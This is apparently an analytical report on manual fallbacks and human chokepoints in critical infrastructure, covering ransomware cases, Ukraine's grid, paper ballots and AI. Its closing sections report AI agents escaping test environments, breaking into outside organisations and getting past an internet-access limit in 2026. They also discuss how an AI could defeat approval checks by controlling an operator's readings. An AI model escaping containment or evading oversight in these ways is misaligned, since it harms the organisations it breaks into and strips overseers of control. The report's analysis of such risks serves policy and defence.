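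One of the organisations had a plan that needed fewer people. It would keep skilled staff around the clock at selected base substations and send inspectors from there to others on fixed routes. If 50 of the 500 sites were bases, staffing them would take about 250 people at normal hours, plus the inspectors. But nobody would be watching most of the other sites at any given moment.

If 500 posts each reported to the control room by telephone once an hour, and each call took three minutes, the control room would also need at least 25 people just to answer. The dispatcher would still be working from figures up to an hour old, whereas SCADA normally delivers new ones within seconds.

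### Organisations that lost their computers

On 19 March 2019 Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with sites in 40 countries, found ransomware encrypting files on its network. It refused to pay the attackers to unlock them. Its smelters ran close to normal with more manual work, which was fortunate because the metal in a smelter can freeze solid if it loses power for more than a few hours. The plants that press aluminium into shapes had more trouble because they couldn't access their customers' orders. A week later most of that division was producing 70–80% of its normal output, but the unit that made building components was almost at a standstill. Some plants worked from printed orders, and retired employees, who might not have been available ten years later, came back to help run things the old way.

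Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. After ransomware hit its office computers on 7 May 2021, the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, although it had no evidence that the intruders had reached the control system. It moved some fuel by hand on shorter stretches, but the main lines stayed shut until 12 May. Filling stations across the south-east ran dry, partly because of panic buying. A year later, following inspections in 2020, the US pipeline safety regulator proposed a fine of nearly $1m. It alleged that Colonial had not planned properly for shutting down and restarting by hand, and that this had contributed to the disruption.

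Hydro was the larger company, but each of its plants could run by itself, whereas the pumps and valves along a 5,500-mile pipeline have to be coordinated. Crews can run part of such a system by hand more easily than all of it, and the same is true of a grid. The organisations FERC consulted said that losing SCADA would most disrupt the steps that require the most coordination.

A week after the attack on Colonial, Ireland's Health Service Executive switched off all its computer systems because of ransomware. Hospital staff wrote notes on paper, carried test results by hand and used their own mobile phones. Emergency care continued, but hospitals cancelled many outpatient appointments and scans. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, apparently without payment, but restoring almost all the systems took until September. The main problem was that doctors and nurses couldn't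 see their patients' earlier scans or records. Fading skill mattered less, because they treat patients by hand every day.

Arkansas City, a Kansas town of about 12,000 people, had an easier time when it discovered a cyberattack on its water treatment plant on 22 September 2024 and switched the plant to manual operation. The city said the water remained safe and the supply did not stop. In January that year, intruders made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, a small Texas town, which then disconnected the controls and ran the system by hand. Operators in a town with one treatment plant need to travel little and may already be in the building.

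| Case | What staff kept running | For how long | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Smelters near normal, with lower output at plants shaping aluminium | Weeks | About NOK 550m–650m ($65m–75m) in the first half of 2019 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Short stretches, with the main lines shut | 5 days | A ransom of about $4.4m, partly recovered, besides the fuel shortages |
| Ireland's health service, 2021 | Emergency care, with far fewer appointments and scans | About 4 months until nearly full recovery | More than €80m by late 2022 |
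| Arkansas City, 2024 | The full water supply | Not given in the city's first statements | Not given in the city's first statements |

At Hydro, at Colonial and in the Irish hospitals, most of the physical equipment still worked, but staff had lost information or no longer trusted their network. So a manual fallback also needs records that people can read when the computers are off. Some of the organisations FERC reviewed kept printed diagrams and instructions at important substations, and one had its crews carry restoration procedures in their vehicles at all times.

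### The "Spare Tire" plan and the grid exercises

Companies that own or run transmission lines set up the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), a voluntary group, after the blackout of August 2003, its chief executive told the Senate (Galloway, 2018). NATF's planners considered something worse than any of these cases, the total loss of SCADA across several regions for several days. Its *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) describes a "Spare Tire" approach, a way to keep the grid going slowly until the proper system is back.

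In a limited survey, companies ranked 11 capabilities they would need. They put voice communication with other organisations first and voice communication with their own staff second. Calculating whether an area's power stations were producing too much or too little came third, and measuring the frequency came fourth. Sending people to substations came seventh. NATF calls such a person a "Human Remote Terminal Unit", after the small computer they would replace.

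NATF acknowledged that running a grid with people, trucks and telephones would be less efficient and less reliable, and that companies couldn't keep it up indefinitely. Companies would also need the same workers to repair damage, so the staffing figures above are too low for any utility with storm or missile damage. NATF expected companies to reduce manual work over time to selected operations, and thought that existing procedures might not cover such a long emergency in detail. It left each company to write and practise its own plan.

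Companies practise together at GridEx, which E-ISAC holds every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). The organisers released their lessons in March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026).

Participants in GridEx respond to simulated attacks without operating live equipment, so they can discover that two companies have different plans for the same line, but not that a switch has rusted shut. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024), a report for the US Congress, criticizes American exercises mainly because they tend to treat each emergency as a single event that hits a healthy grid. In the 2021 GridEx, the attacks lasted two days and the grid was back to normal within two weeks. An emergency that short puts little strain on staffing, because most companies can find enough people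 for two weeks.

The exercises on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, did use real equipment. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a small grid there to test tools for recovering from a cyberattack. In November 2018, utility crews and researchers had to restart it as if the power had been off for weeks and the substation batteries were flat. Another team kept attacking them, cutting off power the crews had already restored and feeding them false readings, so they had to check their instruments' readings. The researchers brought separate sensors and their own communications network to help.

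The crews at Plum Island therefore could not do the job just once. A utility whose attackers are still in its network may have to repeat the same visits, which would multiply the hours in the table above. But the test grid was small and had plenty of specialists, so the exercise tested the tools much better than it tested whether an ordinary utility has enough people.

### Ukraine since 2022

War has strained Ukraine's grid in ways that none of these exercises reproduced, taking workers away while attackers damage both the equipment and its controls. Ukraine entered the full-scale invasion with recent practice in manual operation. Humphreys reports that after the December 2016 attack near Kyiv, operators closed breakers by hand without a full view of the system, which put equipment at risk. The attackers had also tried to disable the protective relays. If they had succeeded, the operators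 could have reconnected equipment that had lost its automatic protection against short circuits.

In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders stopped a cyberattack on a regional utility that had affected nine substations. The security company Mandiant later found that in October attackers had opened breakers through a utility's own control software, causing an outage while missiles were hitting infrastructure across the country. Humphreys lists manual overrides among the reasons cyberattacks did no lasting damage, along with the defenders' experience, foreign help, mistakes by the attackers and some luck, but nobody has separated the effect of each.

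Missiles and drones did far more harm. By spring 2023 they had damaged or destroyed 41 of the 94 most important high-voltage substations in government-held territory. Between 10 October and the end of December 2022, the average household went without electricity for about five weeks in total. A crew can close a breaker by hand, but it can't do the work of a wrecked transformer. Replacing one requires spare equipment and people to install it, and a company that has put all its spare workers on round-the-clock watch has nobody left to do the installation.

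Before the invasion, Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, had stockpiled equipment, built reserve control centres and worked out how the grid would run at different levels of destruction. During the bombing it said it could install a large transformer in three or four days, compared with two or three months in peacetime. The Soviet-era grid helped, because it had been built for more industry than Ukraine now had and could often supply a city by several routes.

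Communications have been a weak point in Ukraine as well. At least once, engineers needed Starlink satellite terminals to restore electricity after attacks on the ground network. In December 2023 a cyberattack shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. Workers in Lviv had to turn off the street lights by hand because the city controlled them through Kyivstar's network.

The war has also reduced the workforce. By late 2025 at least 160 energy workers had died in the war, according to the energy ministry, and Russian forces had sometimes struck a site again after repair crews arrived. Thousands of employees of DTEK, the largest private energy company, have joined the armed forces. Employers that the government classes as critical can normally exempt up to half of their staff who are liable for mobilisation, and the government has allowed higher shares in the energy industry.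 It also suspended a ban on women working underground, and coal mines that had lost men to the army began training women for those jobs.

Ukraine has therefore dealt with its staff shortage mostly by keeping workers and finding new ones. It has also bought some automation. In September 2025 DTEK opened six battery sites with a combined capacity of 200 MW. They can respond to changes in the grid's frequency, a job that was already too fast for human operators. Examples of machines replacing Ukrainian repair crews are much harder to find.

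## Whether a return to human control lasts

Once the control systems work again, a return to human control lasts only if somebody keeps paying for it, and by then there is usually a cheaper way to run the service. In March 2016, two and a half months after the first attack on Ukraine's grid, staff were still operating the affected substations by hand because their remote control was broken.

### Remote control in Ukraine after 2015

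It is unclear when each of the three companies regained full remote control, but they had a strong reason to want it. Kyivoblenergo alone had lost 30 substations in the attack, and staffing them all around the clock would have taken about 150 people, or five per substation.

The best public evidence that Ukrainian utilities kept using remote control comes from later attacks. *CI Fortify*, a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, describes Industroyer2, malware from 2022. Its makers had given it exact values for one Ukrainian substation, and those values would have been little use if only a crew on site could operate the equipment. That October, intruders opened breakers through a utility's own control software. Investigators did not publicly name either utility, so the attacks show that some Ukrainian utilities still used remote control, but not what the three companies had done since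 2015.

Ukraine's government also favored automation. In October 2022, the month Russia began its mass bombing of the grid, it approved a plan to introduce smart grids by 2035. The war has probably strengthened the case for remote switching, because Russian forces have sometimes struck a site again after repair crews arrived, and a dispatcher who can close a breaker from a console doesn't have to send a crew there to do it.

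The companies could restore remote control without removing the manual switches. But those switches had survived in old equipment that nobody had yet replaced, so any modernisation project could remove some of this protection.

### A bill to bring back manual procedures

The attack inspired a bill in the United States, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho introduced in 2016 and reintroduced in January 2017. According to *King, Risch Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Energy Grid from Cyber-Attacks* (2017), a press release from King's office, the bill would take a "retro" approach to protecting the grid by examining low-tech substitutes for automated systems, including "manual procedures controlled by human operators". With such substitutes in place, an attacker would have to touch the equipment physically.

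Even the press release promised only to examine the idea, but a news article called the strategy mandatory, according to Archer News' *“Retro” ideas for the smart grid spark controversy*. Risch's press secretary told Archer News, "There is nothing mandatory in the bill." She said it would fund research and would not direct companies to adopt any particular solution.

The Senate passed the measure in June 2019 and the House in July. It became law on 20 December 2019 as section 5726 of the defence authorisation act for 2020. The enacted text, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, required the Secretary of Energy to set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories. Energy companies could volunteer if the government had already found that a cyberattack on them could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The laboratories would look for new kinds of weakness in the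 companies' control systems and evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most important systems.

The law lists three kinds of technology for the laboratories to evaluate: analogue and non-digital controls, purpose-built control systems, and physical controls. A hand-operated switch could count as a non-digital or a physical control, but the law does not mention manual procedures or human operators. It gave no agency the power to issue new regulations, and it protected companies from liability for staying out of the pilot. Congress authorised spending of up to $10m on the pilot and $1.5m on a working group and reports, but the authorisation did not itself provide the money.

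These terms probably made the bill easier to pass, since it didn't require utilities to change anything. They also left open the hardest question, which was who would pay for the staff. Nigel Stanley of the testing company TÜV Rheinland told Archer News that falling back on manual controls could mean high staffing costs and that qualified people might be hard to find. A study of switches and control boxes wouldn't have solved either problem.

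### Cyber-informed engineering

The Department of Energy set up the working group as a voluntary task force. People from 35 organisations took part, according to the department's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022). They described 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems, and by April 2022 a widely used public catalogue of weaknesses had added three entries that drew on their work. They also compiled a searchable list of more than 75 security standards and produced model layouts for the control systems of substations, power stations, control rooms and smaller energy sources.

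The National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, which the department released on 14 June 2022, came closest to the senators' original idea. Cyber-informed engineering means designing physical equipment with cyberattacks in mind, so that an intruder who gets into the software can do less harm. An engineer might, for instance, choose a pump that cannot build up enough pressure to burst the pipe, whatever commands it receives. The strategy calls for universities to teach this approach and for engineers to apply it to both existing infrastructure and new energy technology.

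Such an engineer can also use protections other than people. *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids*, a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article by Fairley, describes a device by Tim Roxey, one of the three people who had argued for simpler grid equipment in 2015. It guards against an attack that Idaho National Laboratory had demonstrated on a generator in its Aurora test. A large motor or generator has to turn in step with the grid's alternating current. In the test, researchers rapidly changed the relay settings to throw the generator out of step, and parts flew off it. Roxey's box, about the size of two packs of cards, monitors the current and blocks any switching command that would put the machine out of step. It has no network connection, and nobody can reprogram it.

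An intruder would have to go to the site to defeat Roxey's box, as with a manual switch. But the box works automatically, so a utility that installed one in front of every large pump would be safer from this attack without hiring anyone. Fairley reports that the bill also covered better manual backups, keeping some equipment under manual control all the time, and choosing not to install some digital controls in the first place. Of these measures, full-time manual control would most clearly add a recurring payroll cost.

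Marty Edwards, who had led the government's industrial cybersecurity team, told Archer News that cyber-informed engineering didn't automatically mean removing new technology, and that the best answer might be newer technology, new technology with an old backup, or a non-digital device. This flexibility helped the idea survive because it suited equipment makers and utilities that did not want to return to manual work. In April 2026 the department was still sponsoring the programme, according to *Cyber-Informed Engineering*, a web page from NLR, one of its laboratories.

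The pilot's results are harder to judge. The law required a final report to Congress within two years of the first spending. A December 2025 copy of the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* still describes that report as "coming soon", though the department may have given Congress an unpublished version. The main products listed in the document do not include a programme to install or staff manual controls.

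### Three months in isolation

CI Fortify demands more than the 2019 law, but it still aims mainly at isolation. Australia set its goal of three months' isolation in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate also wanted operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely if isolation came too late or an intruder remained inside.

The three-month figure is meant to make managers confront problems they could ignore for a few days. Heidi Hutchison, an official at the directorate, said in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* that a company might manage without its billing system for a week or two, but that three months without it would have some effect on the business. She described full isolation as "probably the last measure of resilience", to be used after a company has closed its less important connections.

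CISA launched its own version on 5 May 2026. Its planners assume that intruders are already in the control network and that telephone, internet and outside suppliers are unreliable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. On 28 July the two agencies and their partners published joint technical guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which tells operators to plan for the extra manual work to last for an extended period.

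CI Fortify calls for staff to replace the automatic exchange of data at the network boundary, and to operate equipment manually if isolation fails. Both kinds of manual work are temporary. When the operator reconnects its networks, the automatic exchange can resume, and the staff who were reading figures over the telephone return to their previous jobs.

Isolation also becomes harder to sustain over time. According to the joint guidance, isolated systems can miss security updates and are harder to monitor from outside. Staff also use more memory sticks and other removable media, which can carry malware into the isolated systems. The computers used to check these media may be missing updates too. Operators therefore have growing security reasons to reconnect, as well as commercial ones.

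WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security information centre, says that complete physical isolation at every site isn't feasible for many utilities. Where sites are far apart and communicate over a telephone company's lines, the agencies recommend strong encryption instead. Other operators may have connections they don't know about. JP Castellanos, who works for a security company, wrote in POWER that most utilities assume they are more isolated than they are. A control system might, for example, take its time signal or check its users' logins through the office network, and stop working properly when operators disconnect it.

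### Who has to do it, and who pays

CI Fortify itself does not bind operators. CISA only urges them to follow the guidance, although Castellanos writes of what it "requires". The joint document uses "must" for good practice and refers readers to their own countries' laws for binding duties. The Australian Signals Directorate is not a regulator, and Hutchison said that the Department of Home Affairs would decide whether to make any of the advice compulsory.

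Operators will probably bear most of the cost and pass it on to customers. Separate switches, servers and communication lines cost money, as do drills that take staff away from other work. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would have to invest, and said the agency had published the advice now so they could include it in multi-year spending plans. Timing matters because an operator already replacing a network can separate it more cheaply than one that has just finished.

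CISA helps operators through assessments. It had started the first few by the launch in May, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations had hit the regional offices meant to support the work. On 21 September, officials said that assessments were still under way and that they would use the findings to write guidance on recovery. They did not say how many operators had managed to isolate their systems or run them by hand. Matthew Rogers, a control-systems specialist at CISA, warned that small tests could mislead. "If you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work," he said, according to MeriTalk.

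In October CISA was preparing tabletop exercises, in which managers talk through an imaginary attack. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, gave no launch date, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. Such exercises are cheap and can reveal gaps in a plan, but they can't show whether a crew still knows how to run a pumping station.

A binding order from CISA would not reach most of the infrastructure at issue, because CISA can issue binding directives to many civilian federal agencies but not to private companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* describes a proposal, published on 6 October, for compulsory security standards covering the government's own operational technology. Congress's auditors had found that, two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to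 list their connected control equipment and similar devices.

### Paper records of votes

American elections show that a move back from machines can last. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress gave the states more than $3bn, largely to replace old voting equipment. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. If a fault or an intruder changed those votes, officials had no independent record to count.

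In 2016 Russian hackers probed election systems in many states and copied voter records in Illinois. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers had changed any votes, but officials could not have checked the results from paperless machines with a hand recount. In January 2017 the US government designated election systems as critical infrastructure.

About 82% of votes in 2016 and 95% in 2020 had a paper record, according to Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA. Estimates for 2024 were about 97% or 98%. The number of votes without one therefore fell from about 25 million in 2016 to between three and five million in 2024.

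Part of the 2020 rise in the share of votes with a paper record came from the pandemic. More than 40% of voters used postal ballots that year, roughly double the share in 2016, and postal ballots are on paper whatever machine a county has in its polling stations. But the share of votes with a paper record rose again in 2024, even though postal voting had fallen to about 30%, so most of the lasting change must have come from new equipment.

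Scanners still count most paper ballots, and people check some of them in an audit or all of them in a hand recount. Paper is therefore a manual fallback rather than manual operation. It creates a human chokepoint only where officials must complete a check before they can certify the result. Some touchscreens print a code for the scanner next to the candidates' names. Voters can check the names but not the code, so the paper is an independent record only if the audit reads the names.

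Voters and officials accepted paper records as a check on voting machines, but there was much less support for removing the machines. When Shasta County, California, tried to count its ballots by hand in 2023, the state passed a law that prevented most places from doing so. Supporters of the law argued that hand counts of whole elections were slow, expensive and prone to mistakes.

### Why the change in voting lasted

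States brought about much of the return to paper voting records by law or official order. Virginia withdrew its approval of paperless voting machines in September 2017, two months before an election for governor, after hackers had broken into several models at a conference. In 2018 Pennsylvania ordered its counties to choose machines with a paper record by the end of 2019. Georgia had already passed a law to replace its old machines when a federal judge barred the state from using them after 2019. Once counties had sold or scrapped the old equipment, they would have had to buy it again to return to paperless voting.

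In 2018 Congress failed to pass a bill that would have promoted paper records nationally, but it provided $380m for election security that year and another $425m in the budget for 2020. States could spend the money on new machines, and many already needed to replace those they had bought with federal grants after the 2000 election. The crisis therefore influenced purchases that counties would soon have had to make anyway.

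The campaign for paper was also much older than the crisis. Computer scientists had warned about paperless voting machines since the early 2000s and helped found Verified Voting, which lobbied for paper records. Florida passed a law replacing most of its touchscreens in 2007. By 2016 campaigners could cite paper-based equipment already in use in other states, and manufacturers could sell it. ES&S, the largest American manufacturer, announced in 2019 that it would stop selling paperless machines as the main voting device in polling stations.

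Officials could also show voters the benefit of the voting equipment they had bought. In November 2020 Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand and confirmed Joe Biden's narrow victory. The paperless machines it had used four years earlier would have left almost no ballots to count by hand except postal ones. The hand count didn't convince everyone, but it gave officials an answer to claims that software had changed the result.

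| Case | Legal duty | Running cost | Visible benefit | Organised support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual switching in Ukraine after 2015 | No known duty to continue it | High, with about five people for each post | High while remote control was broken, much lower afterwards | Little sign of any |
| Securing Energy Infrastructure Act | None on companies | Small for research, with no money for staff | Mostly in an attack | A few senators and engineers, with limited backing for their wider ideas |
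| CI Fortify | None of its own | Separate networks, drills and spare equipment, mostly at operators' expense | In an attack, and sometimes in a storm or equipment failure | Cybersecurity agencies in several countries |
| Paper voting records | Laws or orders in many states | Printing, storage and audits | In recounts and audits | Campaigners, computer scientists, officials from both parties and, later, manufacturers |

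Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, which tended to occur together. But a legal duty alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a return to human control last. The US rule on two-person train crews changed back and forth with the administration because railroads and unions were fighting over a large and permanent wage bill. Few groups had as much to gain from paperless voting. Counties that returned to paper also kept their scanners, so they did not have to hire people to count every vote by hand.

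Utilities may find the difference in visible benefit especially hard to overcome. Suppose, with invented figures, that a manual fallback costs a utility $1m a year and would save it $30m in a serious attack, which has a 5% chance of happening each year. The fallback saves an average of $1.5m a year, so it is worth keeping. But there is a 77% chance that no such attack will happen within five years. A manager who cuts the fallback and leaves after five years will probably appear to have saved $5m at no cost.

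Using manual controls regularly could make utilities less tempted to cut spending on them. A utility that switches a substation by hand during ordinary maintenance keeps its staff in practice and finds broken handles before an emergency, so it benefits from the spending even in a year without an attack. It would still need a reason to order manual controls when it next replaces the substation's equipment. A regulator could require them in new installations, much as states barred counties from buying paperless voting machines.

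## What a crisis involving AI would do to human chokepoints

AI could enter an infrastructure crisis as an attacker's tool, as a control system that goes wrong or as a substitute for missing staff, and a war could involve all three. AI has not caused a long power or water outage in any well-documented case. Predictions about how such a crisis would affect human chokepoints therefore rest mostly on inference from older crises and from incidents in which AI systems broke into computers rather than power stations.

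### Attackers who use AI

Attackers have started to use AI against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and breakers, according to the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. This November 2026 industry report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security business. Snyder's blog post *Time To Get Prepared?* relays an August warning by five US agencies about AI-generated scripts aimed at a family of Siemens controllers. He treats a long blackout as imminent, which goes well beyond the material he quotes.

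The case for human control is much the same as it was in Ukraine. In November 2023 intruders got into a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller was reachable over the internet and still had its factory password. Hammer writes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that the operators took it offline and ran the station by hand. AI can help intruders find many more such controllers, but not turn a valve that only works by hand. If AI makes break-ins more common, a utility should get more use out of its manual fallback.

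However, AI might let an intruder attack many places at once. If a utility has 40 crews, and each needs two hours to reach a substation and close a breaker, together they can close 20 breakers an hour. An intruder who can reopen more than 20 an hour will stay ahead of them, and software can send a command in seconds. The crews can keep the breakers closed only if somebody first cuts the remote connections, as the Ukrainian companies did when they took their SCADA systems offline.

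Many responses to AI attacks favour more technology. The OT Cyber Coalition wants the US government to support AI defences for control systems, alongside better basic security and more resilience. AI developers, security companies, banks and others have signed an open letter asking for wider access to defensive AI, according to the National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls for Collective Action as AI Changes the Threat Landscape*. Some of the signatories sell defensive AI. ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026) reports that CISA, in its October 2026 strategy, promises to lead the deployment of AI that can improve both how infrastructure runs and how operators defend it.

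The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large American companies, says its members are also replacing old equipment faster because AI has increased the risk of attack, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. It admits that the upgrades may interrupt services, and calls for careful testing. The alliance doesn't mention that the upgrades could also remove manual controls, since a company rushing to replace insecure devices may not check which ones a crew could still work by hand.

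Some operators put more trust in keeping control systems separate from other networks. Zoë Yujnovich, the chief executive of National Grid, said that Britain's transmission controls were separate from the company's office computers, so an intruder could not reach them through an infected laptop. LondonLovesBusiness' *Could Britain be plunged into darkness?* also reports her view that three days should be enough to repair the damage from even an extreme attack. Crews could probably keep up manual work for that long. But she thought that attackers were improving faster than defenders. A company can also weaken this separation by connecting new AI products to its control systems.

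### An AI that fails or disobeys

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that American infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) makes a similar complaint about security monitoring, which his company, Dragos, sells.

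How an AI system might fail depends on what a company uses it for. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre report that the AI in and around control systems is mostly predictive models, which detect signs of a failing machine or help balance loads. Companies typically use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their business offices. So for now, a wrong forecast or a missed fault is more likely than a chatbot opening circuit breakers.

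An obvious failure should strengthen human control, at least for a while. If a model predicts an impossible water pressure, the operators will switch it off and do the work themselves. But they might not have much to do, because the two agencies recommend a failsafe that returns the process to "traditional automation or manual" control, and a utility will usually prefer traditional automation. If an AI was adjusting the pumps, the simple controller that ran them before can take over again. The crisis would then restore older automation without adding workers. Similarly, US regulators kept the 737 MAX's software after the crashes but put limits on it.

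False alarms could do more harm to the human check than a dramatic failure. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 readings, one of which shows a real fault. It catches 99% of faults but also raises an alarm on 1% of healthy readings. Operators will get about 11 alarms, ten of them false. After a few weeks they may stop checking, even though the AI is still very accurate by the usual measures and a person is still responsible for acting on its alarms.

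Disobedience is a different problem, because the AI may then be working around the people who supervise it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took 17,600 actions in about four and a half days, according to *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a security specialist's commentary in SC Media. Approving each action for 30 seconds would have taken 147 hours, or between one and two people working around the clock, which a utility could staff. Judging the actions would be harder, because half a minute is very little time to assess a command that looks harmless by itself. The agents had also left the environment where anyone could have made them wait for approval.

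A chokepoint meant to stop a disobedient AI therefore has to be outside the AI's reach. An approval button on the operator's console is of little use if the AI can press it or controls the readings the operator sees before deciding. A padlocked switch in the substation works better, as does an independent gauge. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors or their own senses. They also want companies to log the AI's actions under a separate identity so investigators can tell its commands from a dispatcher's.

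After an incident like this, managers would have good reason to add physical checks, but they would face the objection that each check slows the plant down even when the AI works properly. If utilities choose the most readily available remedy, as aviation and the railways seem to have done, most will restrict the software instead.

### AI in place of missing workers

Earlier automation took years partly because engineers had to build new equipment and write software for each task. The FAA's new workstations were still unfinished more than a decade after the 1981 strike. An AI agent that can read a screen, follow written procedures and type commands could in principle use the existing console. Copying the agent to ten more desks might take minutes. If so, AI could arrive before a shortage ended, as few machines did in earlier crises.

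This is an inference from what AI agents can do elsewhere, and control rooms have obstacles of their own. Somebody must give the agent access, check that it responds quickly enough and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advise companies to test an AI on separate equipment, then on a realistic copy of the system, before using it on the real one. That could take months, and a manager with half the dispatchers off sick might skip it, so the quickest adoptions would probably be the least tested.

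The easiest work to hand over to AI is desk work that leaves the final decision to someone else, such as drafting switching plans, scheduling crews or forecasting demand. Argonne National Laboratory and its partners have built an AI model of the grid that did calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, a laboratory manager said in MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). Such a model could help a dispatcher compare far more options before acting, but it would not replace the dispatcher, just as the FAA's scheduling computers did not replace controllers.

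Physical work would take much longer to automate. To replace a line crew, a utility would need robots that could drive to a site, open a rusty cabinet and cope with a layout that no other substation shares, and factories would have to build each one. Ordinary automation has also reduced the number of people who do this work. Hammer writes that remote connections let two people run a plant that once needed six. An epidemic that kept two workers at home would now leave that plant with no staff, when it once would have left four.

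In a staff shortage, AI could protect human chokepoints by taking over paperwork and routine calls, leaving the remaining dispatchers more time for the decisions that need them. It could also leave the chokepoints in place but make them ineffective, by proposing more steps than dispatchers can properly check. The company could still say that a person approved every step. Suppose a dispatcher needs two minutes to check a proposed switching step, and so can check 240 in an eight-hour shift. If AI agents at four empty desks propose 200 steps each, the dispatcher has only 36 seconds per step.

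It is harder to predict what companies will do with AI once their workers recover than it was with older machines. A company that has bought a machine keeps it because the money is already spent, but it can rent AI software by the month and cancel it. That makes the software easier to adopt in a crisis and, in theory, easier to drop afterwards. If the software costs less than the workers' wages, though, the company may not replace people as they retire, and within ten or 20 years few of its staff will have done the job without AI.

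### When a shortage and an attack come together

The water company example, with its invented figures, shows how the two dangers conflict. The machine cost $2.0m a year and, with a 10% yearly chance of a serious staff shortage, brought benefits of $2.44m. Suppose automating the plants also exposes the company to a 5% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $12m. This raises the expected yearly cost by $0.6m to $2.6m, which is more than the benefits, so the machine is no longer worth buying.

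If *s* is the yearly chance of a shortage and *a* the yearly chance of an attack, the benefit in millions of dollars is 1.44 + 10*s* and the cost is 2.0 + 12*a*. The company should buy the machine when *s* is greater than 0.056 + 1.2*a*. Each extra percentage point in the chance of an attack raises that threshold by 1.2 points. At a 5% chance of an attack, the machine breaks even when the chance of a shortage is 11.6%.

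The company could also buy the machine and keep a third of the workers it replaces. Suppose those workers could run the plants by hand well enough to cut the cost of an attack from $12m to $4m.

| Invented case | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost, with expected attack losses | Net gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a shortage, no attack risk | $2.44m | $2.0m | $0.44m |
| 10% shortage, 5% attack | $2.44m | $2.6m | −$0.16m |
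| 20% shortage, 10% attack | $3.44m | $3.2m | $0.24m |
| 20% shortage, 10% attack, a third of the staff kept on | $2.96m | $2.4m | $0.56m |

When both risks are high, as they would be in a war, the best choice in this example is to have both the machine and the staff. Keeping the staff costs $0.48m a year in wages and saves $0.8m in expected attack losses, assuming they are there for every attack. If mobilisation or illness keeps them away from more than 40% of attacks, they save less than their wages. A government that wants utilities to keep a manual fallback in wartime may therefore have to exempt the fallback staff from mobilisation, as Ukraine did for many of its energy workers.

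If the company already owned the machine, it would keep it running. Running it costs $0.4m a year and the 5% attack risk adds $0.6m, far below the benefit of $2.44m. Switching it off would save money only if the risk of attack passed 17% a year. Fear of attack can therefore stop a company from buying a machine much more easily than it can make the company remove one that is already working.

War could also push AI out of the control room if a utility isolated its control systems, as CI Fortify asks. Isolation would cut off devices whose built-in AI needs an internet connection, as well as AI that runs on the supplier's computers. If AI had been doing the work of absent dispatchers, their posts would be empty again in the middle of an attack. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advise operators to ask suppliers whether their AI can run on site without a constant connection. This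 may be the most important contract question for a utility that plans to use AI during a staff shortage.

Such a crisis could also favor automation. An AI running on site would keep working while the site was cut off, needs no sleep and can't be conscripted. Commanders and ministers may also want decisions faster than a tired operator can make them, and could approve whole classes of automatic action in advance. Ukraine has mostly kept and recruited workers, and has not gone far toward automation.

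### What followed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI lost control of its agents. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations or websites. Another of the year's AI incidents involved access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

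The laboratories responded by restricting their models. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got past a limit on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and testing that let its most capable models use tools.

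In October, CISA, the National Security Agency and a Commerce Department centre published voluntary guidance for AI developers on test environments. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject. The agencies want developers to strengthen the barriers around tests, open their controls to independent auditors and write policies on when to shut down a model or test. They also want executives to take a larger part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks.

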